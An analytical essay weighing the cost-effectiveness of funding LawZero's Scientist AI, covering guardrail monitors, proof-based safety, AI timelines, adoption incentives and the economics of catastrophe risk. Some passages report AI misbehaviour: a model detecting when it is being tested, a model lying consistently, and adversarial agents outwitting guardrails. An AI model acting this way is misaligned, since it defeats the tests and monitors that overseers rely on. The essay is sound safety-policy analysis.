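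In every model, larger inconsistencies went with larger errors, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Part of that link is automatic, because two conflicting answers cannot both be right, but it still lets a system find some of its mistakes without knowing the truth. This is encouraging for one part of the design, because it gives training that penalises inconsistency a useful signal.

The same results weaken the claim that a new design is needed to get this property, since two ordinary models already came close. A model can also be consistent without being accurate. GPT-6.1 Sol's answers were on average about four times as far from the truth as from its own calculations, measured in log-odds. Potash did not test honesty either, and a model that lies carefully can still give consistent answers.

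### Designs that rely on proof

Other safe-by-design researchers want a stronger guarantee. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Bengio and others describe systems with three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the AI meets the specification within that model. The verifier might supply a full proof or an upper bound on the probability of failure.

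Proving that a program is correct works well when people can state exactly what they want. A program that sorts a list is correct if its output is in order and contains the same items as the input. Harm to a person or a society is much harder to define exactly, which is why Bengio objects to writing it as a formula. He also told 80,000 Hours that the dominant proof-based approach would require completely redesigning AI, with many basic questions still open, whereas Scientist AI can reuse existing networks and training methods.

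In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that the most worrying threats are too complex to model in the detail a proof requires. A proof covers a symbolic model of the world, so it applies to the world only as far as that model is accurate. Better automated provers would speed up the checking, but they would not show whether the model or the specification was correct. Proof-based designs therefore look feasible for software and narrowly defined machines, but much less so for a general-purpose AI that deals with people.

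Scientist AI avoids the formula, but someone must still choose the harmful event H. Bengio and colleagues write that a definition of harm able to withstand a system optimising against it would arguably solve the whole alignment problem (making AI do what people intend). They believe an imperfect definition is enough for their purposes, because the predictor has no incentive to exploit the gaps. That reply depends on the predictor having no goals, so it is only as strong as the safety argument. It is weaker still for an agent, because an agent does search for actions that score well.

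### From conditions to one probability

A donor can estimate the probability that the design works by estimating how likely each requirement is to hold if the earlier ones do, then multiplying those probabilities. The figures below are illustrative guesses for the full system, trained from scratch.

| Condition, given those above it | Probability |
|---|---|
| "X is true" keeps its meaning in the subjects that matter | 60% |
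| Affordable training gets close enough to the posterior to be useful | 40% |
| Training does not favour dangerous predictors | 70% |
| The guardrail keeps the total risk low over many answers | 60% |
| All four hold | about 10% |

None of the guesses is especially low, but their product is the 10% used in the worked example. If each guess were 80%, the product would be 41%, and if each were 40%, it would be less than 3%.

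The theorem's limit applies only if its conditions hold, so the theorem does not supply any of these four numbers. If the table is right and the theorem's limit is one in a million, the chance of success falls from 10% to 9.99999%. Lowering the limit to one in a trillion would make no practical difference, while raising the probability of the second condition from 40% to 60% would raise the chance of success from 10% to 15%.

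The product may also be too low, because Bengio describes the theorem's conditions as sufficient but perhaps not necessary. A system that misses one might still be safe and useful. If that happened in 5% of the cases where the conditions failed, the total would rise from 10% to about 15%. A guardrail adapted from an existing model needs a separate estimate, since it would only have to be better than the monitors companies already use.

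## The probability that it arrives in time and is used

Even if Scientist AI works, it might change nothing, because LawZero might finish it after somebody has already lost control of a different system, or finish early and find that no major developer wants it. The worked example used a 30% chance for each of the two steps, arriving in time and being used. Both figures were guesses, but they can be checked against forecasts of AI progress and the recent conduct of AI companies, respectively.

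### LawZero's schedule and the forecasts

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that Scientist AI would not take a decade. He said LawZero would first release its data-labelling software, then a guardrail that is either small or adapted from an existing model. The guardrail could come quickly if enough people joined, he said, but the agent "might take more years than months". He gave no date for a full-size model trained from scratch, which still needs funding. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?*.

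Bengio chose this order because nobody knows when the danger will arrive. He wants an "anytime answer", meaning that LawZero should have something usable whenever it arrives, and something with stronger guarantees if it arrives late.

The time available may be short. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress. One milestone the group forecasts is the superhuman AI researcher, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In the group's November forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect this milestone in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Bengio considers using untrusted AI to design its successors the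 most dangerous bet the companies are making, so the superhuman AI researcher milestone is close to the moment he fears.

The forecast relies mainly on one estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and judged that the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the speed-up.

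The same group's forecasts have moved a lot within a year. In February 2026 its members thought progress was running at about two-thirds of the pace in their scenario, and they pushed the likely arrival of human-level AI back to 2029–2032, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). By April they were moving the date earlier again. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only a slight further change. Less than three months later they brought the date forward sharply, because METR's estimate implied an acceleration that had less than a 4% chance under even their most aggressive model. These forecasts concern slightly different milestones, but a donor should still treat 2027 as one plausible date within a wide range. Even if a superhuman AI researcher arrives, a catastrophe could follow months or years later, or never.

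### How much time a slowdown would buy

Companies could give LawZero more time by slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues for a slower pace, though he calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". He announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. He suggested that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

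The estimated delays are shorter than the year or two Amodei had hoped pacing might gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calculates that the six-week training delay puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, since Anthropic's other research continues. The 60-to-90-day rule would delay the superhuman AI researcher by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by about 37 days, because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

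### A race between two dates

A simple model shows how these dates combine. Suppose that the wait for a usable design averages six years and the wait for the danger averages three. Suppose also that both waits are exponentially distributed, which means that the chance of arrival in the next month, if it hasn't happened yet, never changes. The design then arrives at a rate of 1/6 per year and the danger at a rate of 1/3 per year. The chance that the design comes first is its share of the combined rate:

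P(design first) = (1/6) / (1/6 + 1/3) = 1/3

If funding cuts the average wait for the design from six years to four, the chance rises by nearly 10 percentage points, to (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/3) = 3/7, or about 43%.

The model covers only worlds in which the danger arrives, because the baseline risk already accounts for the chance that it doesn't. It assumes that the arrival dates of the danger and the design are independent and that funding the design does not hasten the danger. It also counts the design as in time if it arrives even one day before the danger, although companies would need months to adopt it.

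The constant rate is the least realistic assumption, since it gives LawZero the same chance of finishing next month as in any later month, even though research has steps that nobody can skip. In the last row of the table, the work therefore takes at least two years, and the averages stay at six and four years.

| Assumption about the race | Design first, average wait of 6 years | Design first, average wait of 4 years |
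|---|---|---|
| Danger after 3 years on average | 33% | 43% |
| Danger after 1.5 years on average | 20% | 27% |
| 3 years, plus a delay of 126 days | 37% | 48% |
| 3 years, plus a delay of 2 years | 52% | 65% |
| 3 years, but the design needs at least 2 | 22% | 31% |

If the danger takes an average of 1.5 years to arrive, it has about an even chance of arriving by the end of 2027. That date matches the middle of the range Lifland and colleagues give for AI that outperforms top experts, so the second row roughly describes the race for someone who accepts their forecast and expects the danger to come with that milestone.

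The chance of winning varies from 20% to 65% across the table, but the gain from funding stays between 7 and 13 percentage points. A donor who thinks the design would eventually arrive without the grant should count only that gain. If a billion dollars bought the improvement in the first row, replacing the worked example's 30% with 9.5 percentage points would raise the cost per expected life saved from about $280 to about $875.

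Delaying the danger by one year would raise the chance in the first row from 33% to 44%, slightly more than the funding does. Slowing the companies and speeding up the design are therefore partial substitutes, and a donor could fund either.

AI could also speed up LawZero's own research. If it halved both average waits, the design's chance would stay at one third, because the model depends only on their ratio. But LawZero would need to keep pace with companies that have far more computing power and their own unreleased models. Bengio's warning about letting untrusted AI design other AI would also apply to LawZero's work.

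### The price of using it

Wiblin estimated in the interview that a separate guardrail as capable as the agent it checks would roughly double the computing cost, because it means training two models. Bengio agreed, but added that a guardrail might need less computing power because it specialises in predicting harm. He also pointed out that companies that use a full-sized language model as a monitor already pay for two models. The extra cost would be much smaller for them.

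Bengio does not expect the full agent to cost significantly more than an ordinary model of the same size, because one network would both plan the actions and check them. But someone must first spend billions on a full-scale version without knowing whether it will sell.

Bengio's main reply on cost is that LawZero can reuse existing networks, training methods and text. If another laboratory invents a better way for networks to remember things or to keep learning after release, LawZero can adopt it. This lowers both the cost of switching and the chance that a rival design makes Scientist AI obsolete.

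### Whether a system without goals can compete

The best-known argument against goal-free AI is the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by Gwern. A tool AI gives people information and leaves the actions to them, as a route planner does. Gwern argues that agents will be both more intelligent and more economically competitive than tools.

The economic argument is that the slowest step in a process limits its overall speed. If human approval takes half the time needed for each decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the overall speed. Human involvement can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, humans at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By about 2007, the computers were so good that human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

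The argument from intelligence is that choosing actions helps a system learn. A medical trial that researchers can stop once the answer is clear often needs far fewer patients than a trial of fixed size. An AI can similarly choose which data to study, how long to think and which experiment to run. Gwern adds that an agent can always imitate a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

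Critics of the essay agree that people will build agents and that agents are useful. But they argue that most of a modern system's intelligence comes from training a very large network to predict fixed data, and that a relatively small addition can turn its predictions into actions. On this view, a developer could keep the predictor free of goals and still sell a capable agent.

Bengio's plans now fit that reply. At the World Economic Forum in 2025 he called the pressure to automate work and cut costs "irresistible", as Goldman reports, and he now intends to build an agent himself. He has therefore conceded much of Gwern's economic argument. The automated guardrail also avoids the delay of relying on a human, because it can get faster as the agent does. If each check took as long as choosing the action, the agent would run at half speed, but this relative slowdown would not grow as both improved.

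The argument from intelligence is harder to settle. Some of the "actions" on Gwern's list happen inside the network, such as attention, which selects the parts of an input to focus on. Scientist AI can keep all of those. But it gives up reinforcement learning on real-world results, which companies use to train many of their agents. Bengio thinks the loss is small, because his method resembles the first stage of ordinary training, which he says works better than reinforcement learning.

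He even expects Scientist AI to be more capable, partly because it would reason in explicit steps, as a mathematician does in a proof. It would also try to identify causes, which should help it perform better when circumstances change. A model that has learned that umbrellas and wet streets go together, but not that rain causes both, might predict that handing out umbrellas would make the streets wet.

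Wiblin doubted this, because companies would presumably be investing in a method that made their models better. Bengio answered that the companies did not understand his work, since he had not yet published the mathematics, and were too busy competing to look at it. The first explanation has weakened since June 2026, when Bengio and colleagues published their safety theorem. The second could still be right, but researchers can only find out whether the advantage exists by training a model.

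### What companies gain and lose by adopting it

Competition limits the attention, as well as the money, that companies can give to a new design. Wiblin suggested that a leading company that moved 20% of its staff to one could fall behind its main rival if the design failed. A company that was already behind would have less to lose and might gamble on something different. Bengio found this plausible but did not name such a company.

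Companies have also been willing to release a model without knowing whether it is safe. Luisa Rodriguez's *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* describes how OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. Outside testers then found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and told OpenAI they could not determine whether it was safe. OpenAI released it anyway. The company's safety rules also allow it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections.

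These events suggest that a safety guarantee alone won't persuade a company under pressure to buy Scientist AI. They also show that the existing tests are failing, which should increase demand for something better. Bengio expects the first customers to be in fields such as banking and the military, where one bad action can be disastrous and buyers may accept a somewhat less capable system.

Amodei describes another way for a safety method to spread. He asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says that after a few of these messages, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, one prominent company's adoption of a method could lead several others to adopt it. But the practices that have spread this way so far did not threaten a company's position, and adopting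 a new training method for its main product would be a much bigger step.

### Governments as regulators and developers

Bengio argues that if the law made developers liable for the harm their systems cause, a guardrail that prevented expensive accidents could pay for itself, so he does not rely on companies volunteering to use one. He also thinks that a working Scientist AI would make regulation easier to pass. Governments now fear that safety rules would give another country the advantage, and they would have less reason to fear this if they could point to a system that was both safe and competitive.

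Regulation and adoption depend on each other. Governments may wait for proof that the design works before they require anything like it, while funding for a full-scale proof may depend on buyers that only regulation would create. A less demanding law could break the deadlock. Amodei wants legislation that would require independent testing and let the government block models that pose an unacceptable risk. Developers would then need some way to pass the tests, and a Scientist AI guardrail with a good record might be one, even though the law would not mention it.

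Bengio's most ambitious reply is that a coalition of governments could develop the system. Countries that cannot match the leading companies at building ordinary agents might do better with a different design. Their governments could value safety as a public good even if it earned no profit, and a reliable system would give them something to bargain with. Canada and Germany are already LawZero's largest backers. A coalition would still have to raise the billions needed for a full-scale model and agree on who controls it.

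Wiblin objected that 10 or 20 governments could use such a system to dominate everyone else, or that one member could seize it. Bengio responded by proposing a treaty in which the members promise to develop AI safely, not to use it to dominate others, and to share the benefits, with inspections to check that they comply. Negotiating the treaty could take years, so the coalition is more plausible if the danger arrives in the 2030s than in 2028.

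### Choosing between the guardrail and the agent

The guardrail is easier to adopt than an agent built on Scientist AI, because a company can add it to an existing agent, remove it if it performs badly and keep its training methods. But it removes less risk, and Bengio calls the case of a fully adversarial agent "hopeless". An agent built on Scientist AI could remove much more risk, but companies would have to replace their main product.

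The table compares the agent and the guardrail using illustrative guesses. The agent column repeats the base example. The guardrail's 75% comes from the race model, assuming an average wait of one year for the guardrail and three years for the danger.

| | Guardrail adapted from an existing model | Full agent trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Works | 50% | 10% |
| In time, given that it works | 75% | 30% |
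| Used, given both | 40% | 30% |
| Share of baseline risk removed | 5% | 50% |
| Expected share removed | 0.75% | 0.45% |

With these guesses, the guardrail is worth more than the agent, even though it would remove only a tenth as much risk if used. It is still worth more as long as it would remove over 3% of the baseline risk. Someone who expects the most dangerous agents to outwit any guardrail could reasonably estimate less than 3%, and would then prefer the agent.

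LawZero can pursue both the guardrail and the agent. Bengio hopes the guardrail will reduce the danger enough to give researchers time to finish the agent. But it could increase the danger if companies took it as permission to release agents they would otherwise have held back.

### One careless developer

Even if a safe design is widely used, some developers may refuse it. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei says that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If the leading company adopted Scientist AI, others could soon build an equally powerful system without that design. Theft could shorten the gap further. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself.

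How much partial adoption helps depends on whether the developers' risks are separate or shared. Suppose there are five developers, the baseline risk is 10%, and four adopt a perfect design. If each developer has an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, perhaps through a careless mistake, the total risk falls from about 10% to 2%. If instead there is a 10% chance that ordinary training makes every sufficiently powerful AI uncontrollable, the fifth developer's system is enough to cause the catastrophe, and the risk stays at 10%.

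Bengio's account of the danger is closer to the shared case, because he blames training methods that all the leading companies use. The four careful developers might still help in that case. Amodei argues that well-directed AI will be among the best defences against carelessly built AI. A trustworthy system could find security flaws or detect an attack before the fifth developer's system did much damage, though nobody knows whether it would act fast enough.

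If adoption by only some developers would not be enough, "used" in the calculation must mean used by every developer able to build a dangerous system. If five developers each had an independent 80% chance of adopting the design, the chance that all five would adopt it is only about 33%, so the worked example's 30% already requires fairly optimistic odds for each developer. A law or treaty that bound all five could raise that figure far more than persuading any one company.

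## How much avoiding a catastrophe is worth

The calculation still needs the baseline risk and the value of avoiding the catastrophe. These matter to a government deciding whether to spend anything on AI risk, and to a donor who might otherwise fund malaria prevention, but they don't affect a choice between two projects aimed at preventing the same catastrophe.

### How likely a catastrophe is

Most published figures come from asking people who study AI. In a survey published in 2024, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and the mean was above 10%, as the economist Charles Jones (2025) reports in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*

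In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley list individual estimates of the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI. The philosopher Toby Ord put the risk at 10% over the next century, multiplying a 50% chance of human-level AI by a 20% chance that it would lead to such a catastrophe. Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 estimate was more than 10% by 2070. All these estimates predate the November 2026 forecasts of superhuman AI researchers in 2027.

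The estimates also cover different events. Respondents to a 2022 survey gave a median estimate of 5% for human extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment. People could survive disempowerment, so multiplying that 5% by 8 billion lives would overstate the expected deaths. The estimates' time periods differ too. Ord's 10% per century is about 1% per decade if the risk is constant, but someone who expects superhuman AI within a few years would put much more of the risk in the first decade.

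The 20% attributed to Bengio dates from 2023, and he has declined to update it. He told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that giving a new figure would be a big commitment about what is going to happen, and that the risk is too high for him anywhere in the range he considers plausible.

A donor doesn't need to settle on one estimate of the baseline risk, and can instead work out how high it would have to be for Scientist AI to beat another use of the money. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (David Thorstad, 2023) cites a 2021 estimate by GiveWell, which evaluates charities, that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. With the base example's other inputs, Scientist AI beats bed nets if the baseline risk is above about 0.6%. If the other four probabilities are each a third as large, the baseline risk must be above 45%. Choosing 5% or 50% therefore doesn't change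 the decision for a donor who accepts the base example's other inputs, but it could for one who finds them too optimistic.

### What governments pay to save a life

Government agencies routinely put a price on small reductions in risk. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their own chance of dying this year by one in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life and estimate it from surveys or from the extra pay people demand for dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

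Shulman and Thornley apply these values to a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They expect it to cost the US government less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. In a world of at most 9 billion people, an American would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in such a catastrophe. The package would therefore save about 181,500 American lives in expectation, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, that is $646 billion, still well above the cost.

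Most of these choices are cautious. The calculation uses the lowest value of a life and the highest discount rate, and it ignores everyone outside the United States. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans already alive, so the result does not depend on concern for future generations. Shulman and Thornley consider a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points a better estimate. With that reduction, the department's main figure for the value of a life, and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

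The 0.1-point estimate is a judgement, however. They defend it by imagining a huge number of worlds that fit the present evidence and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of them. With the cautious inputs, the package fails the test if the true reduction is below about 0.06 points. AI safety and governance also account for at most $10 billion of the cost, so the result supports preventing catastrophes in general more strongly than it supports any particular AI project.

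The same method works for Scientist AI. In the base example, the research lowers everyone's risk of death by 0.045 percentage points, which saves about 148,500 American lives in expectation. With the cautious value and discount rate, those lives are worth about $530 billion to the United States, against a cost of $1 billion. If all five probabilities are cut to a third of their base values, the benefit is still about $2.2 billion. Canada has roughly an eighth as many people, so with the same reduced probabilities its benefit would be only about $270 million, and it would need partners to share the cost.

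The pessimistic version of the programme costs $67,500 per life saved. A government that will pay $7 million to save a life should fund it, but a philanthropist who can save a life for $5,000 with bed nets should not.

### How much a whole country should spend

Jones asks what share of its income a country should devote to reducing AI risk. He begins with Covid-19, when the United States gave up economic activity worth nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts consider AI at least that dangerous, so he suggests that a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile.

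In his model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for a fixed period. At the end of it, an AI catastrophe either kills everyone or never happens. People care only about their own lives, and they should spend more on safety until another dollar would be worth just as much to them as consumption. That gives

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × L

Here s is the share of income to spend on safety, δ is the risk, and L is the value of a person's remaining life divided by one year's consumption. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones starts with η = 0.01, δ = 1% and L = 180, based on a life valued at $10 million and yearly consumption of $56,000. Multiplying the three gives 0.018, which means spending about 1.8% of GDP.

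The full version allows for diminishing returns. In this version, spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, and spending a second year's GDP would remove half of what was left. The period lasts ten years.

| Assumption | Jones's best annual spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
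| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs. In those runs, the risk was low or spending did little to reduce it.

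Jones's baseline answer fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. GDP per person is about $85,000, so spending 15.8% of it every year for ten years costs each American about $134,000. That spending lowers the risk of death from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. Jones appears to have weighed ten years of risk reduction against one year of cost. If the cost covers all ten years and nothing else changes, the best amount to spend in his baseline is zero, and spending is worthwhile only if the risk exceeds about 2.4%. At a risk of 10%, the best amount is again 15.8% of GDP a year. The quick estimate of 1.8% has the same problem and falls to about 0.18% a year over a decade, or roughly $50 billion a year for the United States.

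The case for very large national spending therefore depends much more on the baseline risk than Jones's results suggest. But even where the best national budget in his model is zero, a programme can be worth funding if it is more effective than the spending he assumes. In his baseline, the first billion dollars lowers the risk by about 0.000012 percentage points. The assumed reduction is about 15 times as large in the pessimistic version of the Scientist AI example, and nearly 4,000 times as large in the base example. A donor who doubts that Scientist AI is so much more effective than Jones's average dollar has good reason to doubt the low costs per life.

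### Counting people who are not yet born

Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing, which can greatly raise the stakes if that counts as a loss. The philosopher William MacAskill imagines 10 billion people per century living on Earth for another 500 million years, or 50 quadrillion future lives. On those numbers, the expected number of lives saved in the base example rises from 3.6 million, counting only people now alive, to 22.5 trillion. Many people reject the premise that this is a loss, because they do not think that failing to create happy people harms anyone.

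In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (*Ethics*, 2024), Thorstad accepts the premise for the sake of argument but objects to the arithmetic. Humanity would have to survive every other danger for millions of centuries to reach such numbers. If those dangers stay high, preventing an AI catastrophe adds only a short future.

The simplest model in *High risk, low reward* assumes the same risk of extinction, r, in every century. If r is 20%, the chance of surviving one century is 0.8, two centuries 0.64, and so on. These chances add up to (1 − r)/r = 0.8/0.2 = 4, so humanity can expect only four more centuries. The table applies this formula to the centuries after the AI danger has passed, with 10 billion lives in each.

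| Extinction risk in each later century | Further centuries expected | Future lives expected | Future lives saved in the base example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 40 billion | 18 million |
| 1% | 99 | 990 billion | about 450 million |
| 0.1% | 999 | about 10 trillion | about 4.5 billion |
| None for 500 million years | 5 million | 50 quadrillion | 22.5 trillion |

The correction can reverse a recommendation. Thorstad reworked a published estimate that a $250 billion biosecurity programme would save a year of life for $18 to $50. When he assumed a 20% risk of extinction per century from all causes, the cost rose to between $7,100 and $20,000, well above his benchmark of about $100 for the best health charities.

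Thorstad also doubts that each century would contain 10 billion lives. Birth rates have fallen below replacement in most rich countries, and he cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if current trends continue. In that case, the base example saves at most about 14 million future lives, even if nothing else threatens humanity.

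The main reply is that humanity may be passing through a "time of perils" that ends once it learns to manage its new technologies. One commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a forum discussion of the model, argued that a large population spread across space would be much harder to wipe out than today's. Another pointed out that few known dangers stay at one in five for period after period. For example, people who survive a shooting usually return to ordinary levels of risk. Thorstad answered that a long future generally requires the risk to keep falling quickly and indefinitely, and that anyone who expects this should explain what would cause it.

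The replies can matter even if they are unlikely to be right. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 90% chance that later risk is 20% per century and a 10% chance that it is 0.1%. The expected future then contains about a trillion lives, and the base example saves about 470 million of them. Similar reasoning applies to birth rates. In the thread *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* (Mathers, 2025), Ryan Greenblatt argued that very large populations are not vanishingly unlikely, partly because some people want to create vast numbers of digital minds. Thorstad's criticism therefore defeats the claim that there will almost certainly be quadrillions of future lives, but a modest chance of a long future still adds a great deal to the expected number.

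The 3.6 million lives in the base example include only people who exist now, so none of this affects that figure. Even with a 20% risk in every later century, counting future generations would make the total benefit six times as large.

### Tiny probabilities and single grants

Expected-value reasoning can justify almost any spending if it counts quadrillions of future lives. A billion dollars spent on bed nets at $5,000 per life saves 200,000 people. If 50 quadrillion lives are at stake, any billion-dollar project with more than a four-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction saves more lives in expectation. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning fanaticism, because it lets a tiny chance of an enormous gain outweigh every ordinary good. Shulman and Thornley raise a political version of the problem. A government that gave future lives their full weight might cut pensions and medical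 care to pay for underground colonies that could rebuild civilisation, and voters would soon remove it.

If the base example is roughly right, the case for funding Scientist AI does not depend on the distant future. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, a billion-dollar programme saves more lives in expectation than the same money spent on bed nets if it has more than a one-in-40,000 chance of preventing extinction. The chance in the base example, one in 2,200, is well above that threshold, while the chance in the pessimistic version, one in 540,000, is well below it. A donor who accepted the pessimistic odds and funded the programme anyway because of the distant future would be relying on the kind of argument that critics of fanaticism reject.

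The test for fanaticism should apply to the programme as a whole, not to each grant. If a hundred grants of $10 million paid for the billion-dollar programme, each would on average raise the chance that the design works by 0.1 percentage points and have about a one-in-220,000 chance of preventing extinction. If every donor refused because that chance was too small, nobody would fund a programme that all of them considered worthwhile.

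However, the estimate should count only the benefit that the grant itself adds. A donor who gave $10 million and claimed credit for all 3.6 million expected lives would calculate a cost of less than $3 per life, while the average across the programme is $280. The true figure depends on what would happen without the grant. If other funders would probably have paid for the same work, and the grant raised the design's chance of working by only 0.01 percentage points, the cost would be about $2,800 per life.

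## Neglectedness and the value of an additional dollar

In April 2026, Bengio told 80,000 Hours that even the hundreds of millions he expected from governments would be "peanuts" beside what the leading AI companies have. Five months later, two governments promised LawZero about six times what it had raised from philanthropy. If the usual reasoning about neglectedness is right, a dollar added to this larger total is worth less than a dollar given in 2025.

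### From US$30 million to about US$250 million

LawZero started in June 2025 with 15 staff and about US$30 million in donations, which its founder, Yoshua Bengio, expected to last about 18 months. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025), the donors included Skype founding engineer Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation associated with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt.

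In August 2025 the Gates Foundation gave LawZero a grant for safety benchmarks and algorithms. Hemmadi (2025) reports in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* that LawZero didn't disclose the amount but said its total funding had passed US$35 million. Philanthropic funding then barely grew. Bengio still put it at about US$35 million in April 2026, when he corrected Wiblin's figure of US$100 million.

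By then LawZero was seeking money from governments. In February 2026 Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said that Ottawa had signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer" and that LawZero wanted to grow to more than 200 staff (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*). On 16 September Canada and Germany announced up to C$300 million in funding, which LawZero (2026) said would pay for more researchers, computing infrastructure in Canada and an office in Berlin.

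The reported shares add up to slightly more than the announced maximum of C$300 million. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*, a Polish news report, gives C$150 million from Canada and €100 million from Germany, which it converts to more than C$160 million. That makes at least C$310 million, and the difference is probably due to rounding. The German version of LawZero's press release uses US dollars in its headline but Canadian dollars in its text. At about 72 US cents to the Canadian dollar, C$300 million is roughly US$215 million. Together with the philanthropic money, LawZero has raised or been promised about US$250 million.

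### Comparisons with other spending

That is still little compared with spending on AI development. Wiblin contrasted LawZero with organisations that have "$100 billion", a loose figure that is about 400 times LawZero's total. Global News' *Ottawa to invest up to $1.6B in Canadian AI firm Cohere* reports that Canada alone will invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, which develops AI models. That is more than ten times Canada's share of the LawZero money.

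LawZero is now well funded compared with other AI safety research. There doesn't seem to be a reliable current total for the field, which would have to include work inside the AI companies, but individual grants give a sense of scale. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists grants that include US$3.6 million to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for research on AI trends and US$885,000 to the University of Texas at Austin for safety research. The money the two governments have promised LawZero would pay for about 60 grants the size of MIT's. It is also six times the C$50 million that Canada's national AI strategy gave the country's AI Safety Institute, a figure from CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026).

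The relevant total for estimating what another dollar for LawZero would achieve is the funding for the same problem. The comparison with AI development is of little use here because money spent on making AI more capable has mostly not paid for the early steps towards Scientist AI. Funding for Scientist AI itself is about US$250 million, including money promised but not yet spent. Funding for preventing loss of control by any method also includes spending on the companies' safety teams, so that problem looks less neglected.

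A donor who mainly wants to fund neglected approaches may find better candidates elsewhere. For example, Geoffrey Irving's new nonprofit, Resolution, is pursuing several neglected research bets, according to Reed, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours.

### Why early dollars should achieve more

*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a forum essay, defines neglectedness as the percentage by which one more dollar increases the resources for a problem. An extra million dollars would have increased LawZero's funding by 2.9% when it had US$35 million, but increases it by only 0.4% at US$250 million. If each 1% increase brings the same progress, the next million now achieves about a seventh as much.

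The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt gives a reason to expect this pattern in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. He considers one-off problems, such as building an economical fusion reactor, whose cost nobody knows to within a factor of ten. In his model, each problem has a fixed difficulty D, measured in resources, and spending achieves nothing until it reaches D, when the problem is completely solved. Someone who has little idea of D can treat each doubling as equally likely to contain it. D is then as likely to lie between $50 million and $100 million as between $500 million and $1 billion, although the second range costs ten times as much to search.

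Suppose there is a probability p that D lies somewhere between x and y. Then, for a total spend of z within that range:

Chance of success by the time spending reaches z = p × ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Chance added by the next dollar = p / (z × ln(y/x))

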